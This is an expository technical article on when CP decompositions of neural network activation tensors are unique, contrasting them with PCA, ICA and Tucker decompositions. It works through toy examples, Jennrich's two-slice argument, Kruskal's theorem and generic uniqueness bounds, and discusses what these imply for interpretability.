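# Identifiability of components in tensor decompositions of neural network activations

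## Activation tensors and what it means to identify a component

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, and the numbers these produce are its activations. Tensor decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a large array of numbers into a sum of simple pieces, called components. To study what a network represents, researchers can record its activations, arrange them in an array with three or more axes, and decompose the array. In one of these methods, the CP decomposition, only one set of components adds up to the array under fairly mild conditions, whereas an ordinary matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. This uniqueness alone does not justify reading each component as something the network itself represents.

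### From activation vectors to tensors

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a layer as two steps. An attention step moves information between the tokens' vectors, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The resulting vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and the number is the same at every layer of a given model.

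The residual stream at one token and one layer gives one activation vector. A single prompt yields a vector for every pair of layer and token, and together these vectors form a tensor, here an array with three axes, called modes. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a prompt of 100 tokens and a residual stream of 10,000 coordinates would give a tensor of 96 million numbers. The feature mode is the axis that runs over the coordinates of the activation vector, whereas an internal feature is a property that the network represents and uses in its computation, such as whether the text is in French.

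Single coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for internal features. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Directions in the space matter instead. Neurons and attention heads are not much better candidates than coordinates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. A method that analyzes many layers at once and returns directions is therefore appealing.

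### The CP decomposition

The decomposition is built from outer products. An outer product combines a vector *a* with one number per layer, a vector *b* with one number per token and a vector *c* with one number per coordinate into a tensor. The tensor's entry at layer *i*, token *j* and coordinate *k* is the product of the three corresponding numbers. Every activation vector in this tensor is therefore a multiple of *c*, and only the multiplier varies with layer and token.

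A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of *R* such outer products:

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

Each outer product is a component, and the three vectors that make it up are its factors. With real data, the two sides of the equation are only approximately equal. Storing 20 components takes about 204,000 numbers, compared with 96 million for the full tensor above.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let there be two layers, two tokens and two coordinates. The first component has layer factor (1, 2), token factor (1, 1) and feature factor (1, 0), so it is equally strong at both tokens and doubles from one layer to the next. The second has layer factor (3, 1), token factor (0, 1) and feature factor (1, 1), so it appears only at the second token and fades. Their sum is this tensor:

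| | Layer 1, coord. 1 | Layer 1, coord. 2 | Layer 2, coord. 1 | Layer 2, coord. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The 4, for instance, is 1 × 1 × 1 from the first component plus 3 × 1 × 1 from the second.

The table fits the tensor on a flat page by keeping tokens as rows and merging layers and coordinates into a single set of columns. This rearrangement is called an unfolding, and a tensor has one for each mode. Matrix methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) need an unfolding, and they do not use information about which columns belong to the same layer.

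Layer 1 alone, with rows (1, 0) and (4, 3), does not determine the components. The two components above reproduce it, but so does another pair: token factor (1, 4) with feature factor (1, 0), plus token factor (0, 3) with feature factor (0, 1). Only the original pair also fits layer 2. To match that layer's top-left entry, 2, the first component of the alternative pair would have to be doubled, which would put an 8 where the tensor has a 3.

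Uniqueness here ignores the order of the components and how scale is divided among each component's factors. For example, doubling a component's layer factor and halving its token factor leaves the product unchanged. Flipping the signs of two factors also leaves it unchanged, so the sign of a feature factor means nothing by itself.

The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of components that reproduces it exactly, which is two in the toy case. Unlike the rank of a matrix, it can exceed the length of every mode, as Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) note in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*. Kolda and Bader add in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* that computing it is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Analysts therefore choose how many components to fit, and this number is called the chosen rank. Kolda and Bader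 also note that any tensor of size *I* × *J* × *K* has an exact CP decomposition with at most as many components as the smallest of *IJ*, *IK* and *JK*. Since every tensor has a CP decomposition, only one with few components could be evidence of structure.

A Tucker decomposition also has a set of factors for each mode, but adds a core array that lets any layer factor combine with any token factor and any feature factor. CP is the special case in which the core is diagonal. The extra freedom makes the Tucker decomposition non-unique, because any invertible remixing of the factors can be undone by changing the core.

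### Four ways to build the tensor

The same formula applies whatever the modes stand for, and the meaning of a component depends on that choice.

The tensor described so far is **layer × token × feature** for one prompt. A component is a direction in activation space with one profile over layers and another over tokens. This builds in the trilinear assumption that each component keeps a fixed profile in each mode and changes only in strength across the others. The assumption is somewhat plausible for the layer mode, since Elhage and colleagues observe that information a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until another layer actively removes it. Because all the data come from a single prompt, a component may describe the prompt more than the model.

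A **prompt × token × feature** tensor covers many prompts but only one layer. A shared token profile makes sense only if each token position plays the same role in every prompt. This is true of prompts built on a template, with a country name always in the same slot, but not of ordinary text.

A **layer × prompt × feature** tensor avoids the alignment problem by keeping one vector per prompt at each layer, such as the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar arrangement for image classifiers. Each layer has its own matrix, with one column per test image, and a joint factorization gives each image a single set of scores shared by all layers, while each layer keeps its own neuron factors. Layers in a convolutional network usually differ in size, so they could not share these factors. A residual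 stream has the same width at every layer, which makes a true three-way tensor possible, but CP then imposes the stronger constraint that all layers share the same directions.

**Feature × feature × context** is a stack of covariance matrices. For each context, say a language or a type of document, one computes how every pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. Suppose that the activation vectors are sums of fixed directions, and that within each context the strengths of these directions are uncorrelated. The covariance between coordinates *i* and *j* in context *k* is then

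$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{ir}\, c_{jr}\, v_{kr}$$

where *v* is the variance of direction *r* in context *k*. This is a CP decomposition whose two feature factors coincide. A component is a direction whose variability rises and falls from context to context. Individual tokens have dropped out, and so have the average activations. The matrices are also very large, with 100 million entries per context for 10,000 coordinates, so an analyst will usually have to compress the feature space first.

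### Origins

According to Kolda and Bader, Frank Hitchcock proposed writing a tensor as a sum of outer products in 1927, and the psychologist Raymond Cattell suggested analysing data along several axes at once in 1944. Neither proposal attracted much notice. The method took hold in 1970, when two psychometrics papers introduced it independently. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang called it CANDECOMP and Richard Harshman called it PARAFAC, and the name "CP" combines the two. Harshman's paper also contained the first uniqueness result, which he credited to Robert Jennrich.

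Chemists took up tensor decompositions in 1981, and Joachim Möcks rediscovered CP in 1988 while working on brain imaging. CP, which neuroscientists call tensor component analysis, suits their data because recordings of many neurons over time and repeated trials already have three modes. *WormTensor*, a paper on the nervous system of a roundworm, cites an analysis that split mouse recordings into neuron, time and trial factors, which revealed gradual changes as the animals learned.

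Which mode looks simple can be informative. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* reports that recordings from visual cortex had the fewest degrees of freedom along the neuron mode, while recordings from motor cortex had the fewest along the mode for experimental conditions. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that a fixed pattern across neurons can miss stereotyped sequences of activity and slowly changing codes, and they propose a less restrictive decomposition.

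### Three claims about a component

A component is identifiable when the data determine it, up to the order of the components and the scaling of their factors. People use the word for three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that an exact decomposition is unique, that an analyst can recover the components from noisy data with an imperfect model, and that the recovered components are internal features of the network.

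Even a tensor of pure noise often has unique components, because uniqueness is an algebraic property. Given an exact decomposition, one can often prove from its factors alone that no other exists with as few components, regardless of where the tensor came from. In simulations that Kolda and Bader report, about 79% of 2 × 2 × 2 arrays filled with random draws from a normal distribution have rank two, and the rest have rank three. Nearly all the rank-two arrays have exactly one decomposition into two components.

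Real activations are never exactly a short sum of outer products, so to recover components the analyst searches for the closest such sum. The standard algorithm, alternating least squares, solves for the factors of one mode at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the modes until the fit stops improving. Kolda and Bader warn that it may miss the best fit and that its answer can depend heavily on the starting guess. Even with a perfect algorithm, small changes in the data might change the components substantially. Borsoi and colleagues treat this robustness separately from uniqueness, and the stronger guarantees they cite require special conditions, such as nearly orthogonal factors.

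According to *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026), classical tensor decomposition typically aims to recover ground-truth latent factors. In a simulation, the researcher builds in those factors and can count how many are recovered. Nobody has a list of the true factors for a trained network. Refitting from new starting points or on fresh prompts can show that components are stable, but this does not establish that they are correct.

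A component can be unique without being meaningful. Borsoi and colleagues write that uniqueness guarantees "allow for a direct interpretation of their factors". This is fair for much of the work they review, where the tensors come from the derivatives of a network of known form and the factors correspond to its weights. An activation tensor has no such derivation. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) also recommend CP for its uniqueness when the factors are supposed to carry meaning, but they caution that the factors of an activation tensor do not automatically correspond to topics, syntactic roles or semantic features. Their caution is warranted, because a unique and stable set of components completes at most the first of the three steps into which Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network: decomposing it, describing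 what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The test has to involve the network's own computation.

Fluorescence spectroscopy shows what is needed to match a CP component to something real. A chemist can shine light of many wavelengths on a set of water samples and record the light they emit, producing a tensor with modes for sample, excitation wavelength and emission wavelength. If the samples obey Beer's law, each fluorescent compound contributes a fixed excitation profile times a fixed emission profile times its concentration, which is exactly one CP component. In this ideal case, the decomposition can identify and quantify real compounds, as Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues explain in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* (2013), though they add that many practical difficulties arise in interpreting the measurements chemically. The chemist has a physical law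 that explains why the data should take the CP form, and can compare a component with the measured spectrum of a pure substance. Transformer activations have no known law of that kind, and no equivalent of a pure substance to compare a component with.

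## What PCA determines and what it leaves open

PCA is the usual way to split a matrix of activations into components. It nearly always gives a single answer because it imposes extra conditions on the components, which a network's internal features need not satisfy.

### The freedom in any matrix factorization

Take the activation vectors of one layer and make them the columns of a matrix *X*, with one row per coordinate and one column per token. Splitting *X* into *R* components means writing it as *AB*ᵀ. The columns of *A* are directions in activation space, and the columns of *B* hold each direction's strength at every token. For any invertible *R* × *R* matrix *G*,

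$$X = AB^{\top} = (AG)\,(BG^{-\top})^{\top}$$

because *G* and its inverse cancel in the middle. The columns of *AG* are mixtures of the old directions, the strengths change to compensate, and the fit is exactly as good as before. This is why layer 1 of the toy case had two possible pairs of components. The *G* that links them keeps the direction (1, 0) and subtracts it from (1, 1), which gives (0, 1).

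*G* contains *R*² numbers, and only *R* of them account for harmless rescaling. With 20 components, an analyst can still choose 380 numbers freely. Recording more tokens does not help, because it makes *B* longer without restricting *G*. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, call this the "rotation problem", although *G* can also skew and stretch.

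### What PCA adds

PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular and their strengths (scores) to be uncorrelated across tokens. The analyst subtracts the average activation vector, computes the covariance matrix of the coordinates, and finds its eigenvectors, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones.

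If all the eigenvalues differ, PCA determines the directions up to sign. If two are equal, the data vary equally in every direction of a plane, and any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane will do.

PCA also has guarantees that CP lacks. A best approximation with *R* components always exists, and it consists of the first *R* principal components (the Eckart–Young theorem). Its average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. Software can compute it directly, without a starting guess, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes PCA as fast, stable and scalable. The solutions are also nested, so raising *R* adds new components without changing those already found.

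This optimality holds for a fixed number of components, not a fixed number of parameters. Williams and Linderman cite recordings from mouse prefrontal cortex for which a tensor decomposition with 100 times fewer parameters than PCA was nearly as accurate.

With noisy data, the subspace spanned by the first *R* components is stable if a large gap separates eigenvalue *R* from the next one. An individual direction is stable only if its own eigenvalue is well separated from all the others. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 2 and 1, and sampling error adds a spurious covariance of 0.05 between them. The principal directions then turn by about 3 degrees. If the variances are 1.1 and 1, the same error turns them by 22.5 degrees. In both cases, the plane containing the two directions does not change, because the error only mixes them with each other.

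Williams and Linderman say that PCA identifies only the subspace of greatest variance, since many coordinate systems describe that subspace equally well. The principal directions are one such system, and they fit the data no better than the others.

### A unique answer that is neither feature

Suppose that a network has two internal features with directions *a*₁ = (1, 0) and *a*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that their strengths vary independently across tokens, each with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix is then

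$$C = a_1a_1^{\top} + a_2a_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *C* by *a*₁ + *a*₂ = (1.6, 0.8) gives (2.56, 1.28), or 1.6 times the original vector. Multiplying it by *a*₁ − *a*₂ = (0.4, −0.8) gives (0.16, −0.32), or 0.4 times the original vector. The eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4, are far apart, so PCA has exactly one answer, which is the sum of the two features and their difference. The first component lies halfway between the features, 27 degrees from each, and accounts for 80% of the variance. If *a*₁ stood for French text and *a*₂ for formal text, the first component's score would rise equally with either.

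Even infinitely many tokens would not change this answer, because *C* would stay the same. A network whose real features were the perpendicular pair, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, would also have the same *C*, so the covariance matrix alone cannot distinguish the two networks. Data from a second context could distinguish them if the variances of *a*₁ and *a*₂ changed by different factors.

Unequal variances help only partly. If the strength of *a*₁ has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the first principal component is within about 7 degrees of *a*₁. But the second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 44 degrees away from *a*₂. PCA recovers both features only if they are perpendicular and differ in variance.

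Williams and Linderman describe an example of this mixing in the salamander retina, where researchers collected the visual stimuli preceding each spike of a neuron and factorized the resulting matrix. PCA blended the signals of several of the cells that feed the neuron. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in either factor, gave components that closely matched the areas of the visual field those cells respond to, as measured in separate experiments. Under certain conditions, this constraint rules out every *G* except those that only reorder and rescale the components. The method is hard to apply to language models, whose activations are often negative. Barez and colleagues warn that the preprocessing needed to remove the negative values may distort the structure of the activations.

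### Stretching the feature space

Principal components also depend on the units of the coordinates. If the second coordinate in the example doubles in scale, the features become (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), and the first principal component points 61 degrees away from the first axis. Undoing the scaling returns the features to their original values but moves the component to 42 degrees, not the 27 degrees that PCA gave on the original data. The feature factors of an exact CP decomposition would also return to their original values, because any invertible linear map of the feature mode transforms them in the same way as the data.

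Rotations don't cause this problem, because the principal components rotate with the space. But some activation spaces have no natural scale either. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, takes a weighted average over tokens, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. We could build a stretch into the first matrix and reverse it in the second. The head's output would stay the same, but the vectors between the two matrices would have different principal components.

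The residual stream is less flexible, because most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before each layer uses it, and stretching some directions more than others would interfere with this. Its variance is still a poor guide to what matters. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. They attract attention to those tokens and can be nearly the same whatever the input.

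A small choice about the data can change the first component entirely. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token position, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Where PCA helps and how it compares

PCA works well for finding a dominant direction so that an analyst can handle it separately. Delisle and Tan did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. SAEs trained from different random starts used different sets of directions to reconstruct the first principal component, and these sets made up most of the directions that looked important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important directions had no match in another run. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterward raised the share of the top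 50 directions that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

PCA is also useful for compressing activations before fitting a CP decomposition. Projecting the feature mode onto a few hundred principal directions preserves any component whose feature factor lies in their span, but it may lose features with little variance.

PCA has done badly as a source of internal features in most recent comparisons, though some test it more fairly than others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well various methods could detect and steer 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 models. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA scored below most of the other methods, including SAEs, on both tasks. But Wu and colleagues used PCA in an unusual way. For each concept, they took activations only from texts that expressed it, subtracted the average, and kept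 the first principal component. The subtraction removes whatever those texts have in common, which may include much of the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept keeps the common part, and it was among the best methods for detection.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating the variables a model computes with, is a better test. A learned mask selects the elements of a given basis that best match a variable, and intervening on those elements tests whether they control the model's behavior. Principal components and SAE features generally did no better than the raw coordinates, which are an undemanding baseline because rotating the residual stream leaves a model's behavior unchanged. PCA did very poorly on a multiple-choice task. A method that learned its directions with supervision did best.

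One explanation for these results is that the useful directions differ from one kind of text to another. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that fits a separate low-dimensional subspace to each region of activation space. On the same multiple-choice task, the method beat SAEs by up to 15 points, and on a Gemma model it also beat PCA.

PCA's reconstruction is optimal only among methods that use one fixed subspace for all tokens. An SAE can use a different set of directions for each token. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, with 64 active directions, reconstructed more of the variance outside the first component than 64 principal components did, but they still missed 12–33% of that variance.

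### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotation by assuming that the directions' strengths are statistically independent and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The directions need not be perpendicular. Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that the directions in an exact mixture of such sources are identifiable up to order and scale. This result fails if two or more sources are Gaussian.

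ICA usually starts by whitening the data, which means rescaling them along the principal components so that every direction has a variance of 1. This uses all the information in the covariance matrix and leaves only a rotation undetermined. ICA then picks the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves.

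Suppose that the strengths of *a*₁ and *a*₂ are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first principal component's score is proportional to their sum, which is −2, 0 or 2, and the second's is proportional to their difference. These scores are uncorrelated but not independent, since whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. Rotating the principal components by 45 degrees in the whitened space gives the features. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, is −1 for both scores and −2 for both original strengths. If the strengths were Gaussian, rotating the whitened data would not change its distribution.

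Psychometricians have long run PCA and then applied Varimax, a rule for choosing a rotation. Moran and Aragam report that this practice lacked a theoretical justification until 2023, when Rohe and Zeng proved that it recovers the underlying factors if those factors have a suitable heavy-tailed distribution.

The assumptions of ICA may not suit language models. Features such as "French text" and "French names" will occur together, and standard ICA cannot find more components than the space has dimensions. The algorithm can also fail even where the theorem applies. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to a million activations from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and only 2 layers passed the strict convergence test. Dividing every activation vector by its length raised this to 8, and a looser test raised it to 10. However, if the raw activations were an exact linear mixture of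 independent sources, the rescaled ones generally would not be.

The resulting directions were nevertheless more useful than principal components. When Liu and Han gave a simple classifier only the few components that best separated, say, world news from other news, ICA consistently beat PCA across three language models. Annotators could also describe 127 of 150 randomly sampled ICA components with high confidence. The choice of rotation would matter much less if the classifier could use every component, so the classifier test mainly measures how well individual directions line up with human concepts. It does not establish that the sources are independent, the condition that would make the directions identifiable.

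### Tucker decompositions

Moving from a matrix to a tensor does not by itself remove the rotational freedom. A Tucker decomposition of a layer × token × feature tensor has the form

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{p,q,s} g_{pqs}\, a_{ip}\, b_{jq}\, c_{ks}$$

where *g* is the core array, which can absorb a separate remixing of each mode's factors. With 20 factors per mode, this leaves 1,140 free numbers after rescaling, three times as many as in the matrix case.

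A common way to choose among the solutions is to find the principal directions of each unfolding separately, but this has the same problem as PCA. If the feature unfolding has the covariance matrix of the two-feature example, the feature factors are again the sum and difference of the features.

A statistical model of the core does not necessarily determine the rotation of the factors. In *Probabilistic PCA on tensors*, Zhen and Zwiernik (2025) model the core's entries as independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Rotating such a core leaves its distribution unchanged, so all rotations of a mode's factors fit the data equally well, and Zhen and Zwiernik fix the rotation by convention. CP's diagonal core is more restrictive, because remixing the factors would usually produce nonzero entries off the diagonal.

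## When a CP decomposition is unique

A single matrix does not restrict *G*, because changes in the strengths can undo any remixing of the directions. A CP decomposition must fit several matrices with the same directions, and two matrices are often enough to rule out every *G* except those that reorder and rescale the components.

### The two-slice argument

Fixing one index of a tensor, such as the layer, leaves a matrix called a slice. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the slices for two layers, with one row per coordinate and one column per token. If the tensor is an exact sum of *R* components, then

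$$X_1 = A D_1 B^{\top}, \qquad X_2 = A D_2 B^{\top}$$

As in the discussion of PCA, the columns of *A* are directions in activation space. The columns of *B* are the token factors, and the diagonal matrices *D*₁ and *D*₂ hold the strength of each component at the two layers. Suppose for now that *A* and *B* are square and invertible, and that no strength in *D*₁ is zero. Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first gives

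$$X_2X_1^{-1} = A D_2 B^{\top} B^{-\top} D_1^{-1} A^{-1} = A\,(D_2D_1^{-1})\,A^{-1}$$

The token factors cancel, and the right-hand side is an eigendecomposition. Each feature factor is an eigenvector of the product, and its eigenvalue is the component's strength at the second layer divided by its strength at the first. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to scale. So if no two components have the same ratio of strengths, the two slices determine *A*. The token factors then follow from *A*⁻¹*X*₁, whose rows are the token factors multiplied by the strengths in *D*₁.

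The toy case from the first section shows this with the modes swapped. With tokens as rows, layer 1 has rows (1, 0) and (4, 3), and layer 2 has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying layer 2 on the right by the inverse of layer 1 gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (5/3, 1/3). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are the two token factors. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1/3, because the first component doubles between the layers and the second falls to a third.

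Most tensors of interest have fewer components than coordinates or tokens, so *A* and *B* are not square. The argument still works if the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, because the analyst can first restrict both slices to the *R*-dimensional spaces that the data span. With more than two layers, the analyst can replace *X*₁ and *X*₂ with two random weighted sums of all the slices. The ratios then differ unless two components have proportional layer factors. The decomposition is therefore unique if *A* and *B* have linearly independent columns and no two columns of *C*, the matrix of layer factors, are proportional. The argument is named after Robert Jennrich because of the result that Harshman credited to him in 1970, although the first published algorithm based on it seems to date from 1993.

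Most random 2 × 2 × 2 arrays have exactly one real decomposition into two components, because the product of one slice and the inverse of the other has two different real eigenvalues. For the rest, the eigenvalues are complex, so no such decomposition exists.

### A second context for the two features

PCA could not recover *a*₁ = (1, 0) and *a*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from a single covariance matrix. Suppose that a second set of texts becomes available in which the strength of *a*₁ has a variance of 4 and that of *a*₂ still has a variance of 1. The two covariance matrices are

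$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix}4.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Each has the form *ADA*ᵀ, where *D* holds the variances, so the two-slice argument applies with *B* equal to *A*. The product is

$$C_2C_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2.25\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies (1, 0) by 4 and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so its eigenvectors are *a*₁ and *a*₂. The eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are the factors by which their variances changed. PCA on an equal mixture of the two sets of texts would give a first component 12 degrees from *a*₁ and a second 49 degrees from *a*₂.

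The second context helps because the two variances change by different factors. If both rose to 4, *C*₂ would equal 4*C*₁ and the product would be 4 times the identity matrix, so every vector would be an eigenvector. The sum and difference that PCA found would then fit both contexts exactly, as would infinitely many other pairs. Adding more contexts in which both variances change by a common factor would not help.

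However, two contexts are not enough to test whether the model is right, because any two invertible covariance matrices of size *p* × *p* have an exact joint decomposition into *p* components, even if they come from networks with nothing in common. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (Wang, Bhate and colleagues, 2026) develops the decomposition of stacked covariance matrices into a general method and gives counts that show when the data could contradict the model. With *k* contexts, a decomposition into *p* components has *p*(*p* + *k* − 1) free parameters, while the covariance matrices contain *kp*(*p* + 1)/2 distinct entries. These counts are equal for two contexts, but with three contexts and 100 coordinates, 10,200 free parameters must fit 15,150 entries. In the two-feature example, a third context is consistent with *a*₁ and *a*₂ only if the off-diagonal entry of its covariance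 matrix is 0.75 times the lower-right entry.

### Kruskal's theorem

The two-slice argument does not apply when there are more components than tokens, because the token factors are then linearly dependent. Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem allows dependence in one mode if the factors in the other modes are sufficiently independent. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number *k* such that every set of *k* columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only one such set. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has rank 3 but k-rank 2, because the first three columns lie in a plane. If two columns are proportional, the k-rank is at most 1.

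Suppose that a tensor has an exact decomposition into *R* components, with *R* at least 2, and that

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2$$

When a CP decomposition into *R* components is unique, no decomposition with fewer components exists, so *R* is the rank of the tensor. An analyst can therefore sometimes prove the rank of a particular tensor, even though computing tensor rank is NP-hard in general.

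The condition covers the case that Borsoi and colleagues describe as the simplest, in which *A* and *B* have k-rank *R* and *C* has k-rank 2. It fails for a single matrix, as it should, because *C* then has only one row, so its k-rank is at most 1 and the sum is at most 2*R* + 1. The theorem can also apply to tensors with more components than the length of any mode. For example, five components in a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor can have a k-rank of 4 in each mode, which gives the required sum of 12.

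For a tensor with *N* modes, the k-ranks must add up to at least 2*R* + *N* − 1, a condition that Tarasov and colleagues also give in their survey. An extra mode adds its k-rank to the sum but raises the required total by only 1, so it usually makes uniqueness easier to guarantee.

Kruskal's proof does not provide a way to find the components. According to Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan's *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, the later simplifications do not either, and previously only the two-slice case had an algorithm that needed no extra assumptions. Their proof provides a method for the general case. An analyst who fits the components by alternating least squares can still use the theorem by checking the k-ranks afterward, if the fit is exact.

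### What the theorem guarantees for activations

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per layer, so a 64-token prompt gives a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor. The k-rank of a factor matrix cannot exceed the number of components *R* or the length of its mode. When *R* is between 65 and 768, the largest possible k-ranks are therefore 12 for layers, 64 for tokens and *R* for features. With these values, Kruskal's condition becomes 12 + 64 + *R* ≥ 2*R* + 2, which holds for *R* up to 74.

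If the token and feature factors are as independent as possible but the layer factors are not, the guarantee becomes weaker:

| k-rank of the layer factors | Largest *R* that the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| 12 | 74 |
| 6 | 68 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 1 | none above 1 |

So the theorem allows considerable dependence between layer factors, as long as no two are proportional. With 100 prompts whose token positions line up, adding a second prompt mode would make the tensor four-way and raise the best case from 74 components to 173.

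To confirm the best case, in which the 74 layer factors have a k-rank of 12, an analyst would have to examine every set of 12 factors, and there are about 22 trillion of them. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) warn of this combinatorial growth in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*. Checking for proportional pairs takes much less computation, since 74 factors form only 2,701 pairs. When the feature and token factors are independent, the decomposition is unique as long as no two layer factors are proportional.

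### Generic uniqueness

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, and many decompositions that fail it are unique. When a tensor has one very long mode, its decomposition can be unique at ranks far above those the condition covers.

Each of the 768 coordinates gives a 12 × 64 matrix, with one row per layer and one column per token. All these matrices are weighted sums of the same *R* rank-one matrices, each the outer product of one component's layer factor and token factor. If the feature factors are linearly independent, the data determine the *R*-dimensional space that these rank-one matrices span. If the only rank-one matrices in that space are these *R* and their multiples, no other choice is possible and the decomposition is unique.

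Counting dimensions indicates when this happens. A 12 × 64 matrix has 768 entries, but a rank-one matrix has only 12 + 64 − 1 = 75 free parameters. A typical *R*-dimensional subspace contains no rank-one matrices beyond those it contains by construction, as long as *R* + 75 is at most 768. The limit is therefore (12 − 1)(64 − 1) = 693 components.

*On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) proves that this limit is exact for complex tensors with a sufficiently long third mode. For an *I* × *J* × *K* tensor with *K* at least (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) + 2, the decomposition is generically unique if and only if *R* is at most (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1). Here the third mode has 768 coordinates, above the required minimum of 695. Domanov and De Lathauwer proved that uniqueness up to this limit also holds for real tensors.

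Beyond the limit, uniqueness fails. A typical 3 × 3 × 5 tensor with five components, one more than (3 − 1)(3 − 1), has exactly six decompositions over the complex numbers. The space spanned by its five 3 × 3 slices contains six rank-one matrices, and any five of them give a decomposition. For the 12 × 64 × 768 tensor, going from 693 components to 694 raises the number of candidate rank-one matrices to about 4 trillion, and any 694 of them give a decomposition.

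Short modes can also produce exceptions to uniqueness. Chiantini and Ottaviani showed that a typical 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions. Such a tensor could record how often each combination of the four DNA bases occurs at three positions, with each component representing a type of DNA string. Two sets of six types would then fit the frequencies perfectly, and collecting more DNA would not help an analyst choose between them.

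| Shape | Largest *R* under Kruskal's theorem, at best | Largest *R* with generic uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 × 5 × 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 14 | 35 |
| 12 × 64 × 768 | 74 | 693 |

The middle two generic limits come from a formula that Domanov and De Lathauwer report. Other mathematicians verified by computer that it holds for tensors with up to 15,000 entries, apart from a few known exceptions.

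Uniqueness is "generic" if drawing all the factors at random from a continuous distribution gives a unique decomposition with probability one. Non-unique cases exist, but they take up zero volume in the space of possible factors. Training does not draw factors at random, so a generic uniqueness theorem does not establish that any given network's decomposition is unique.

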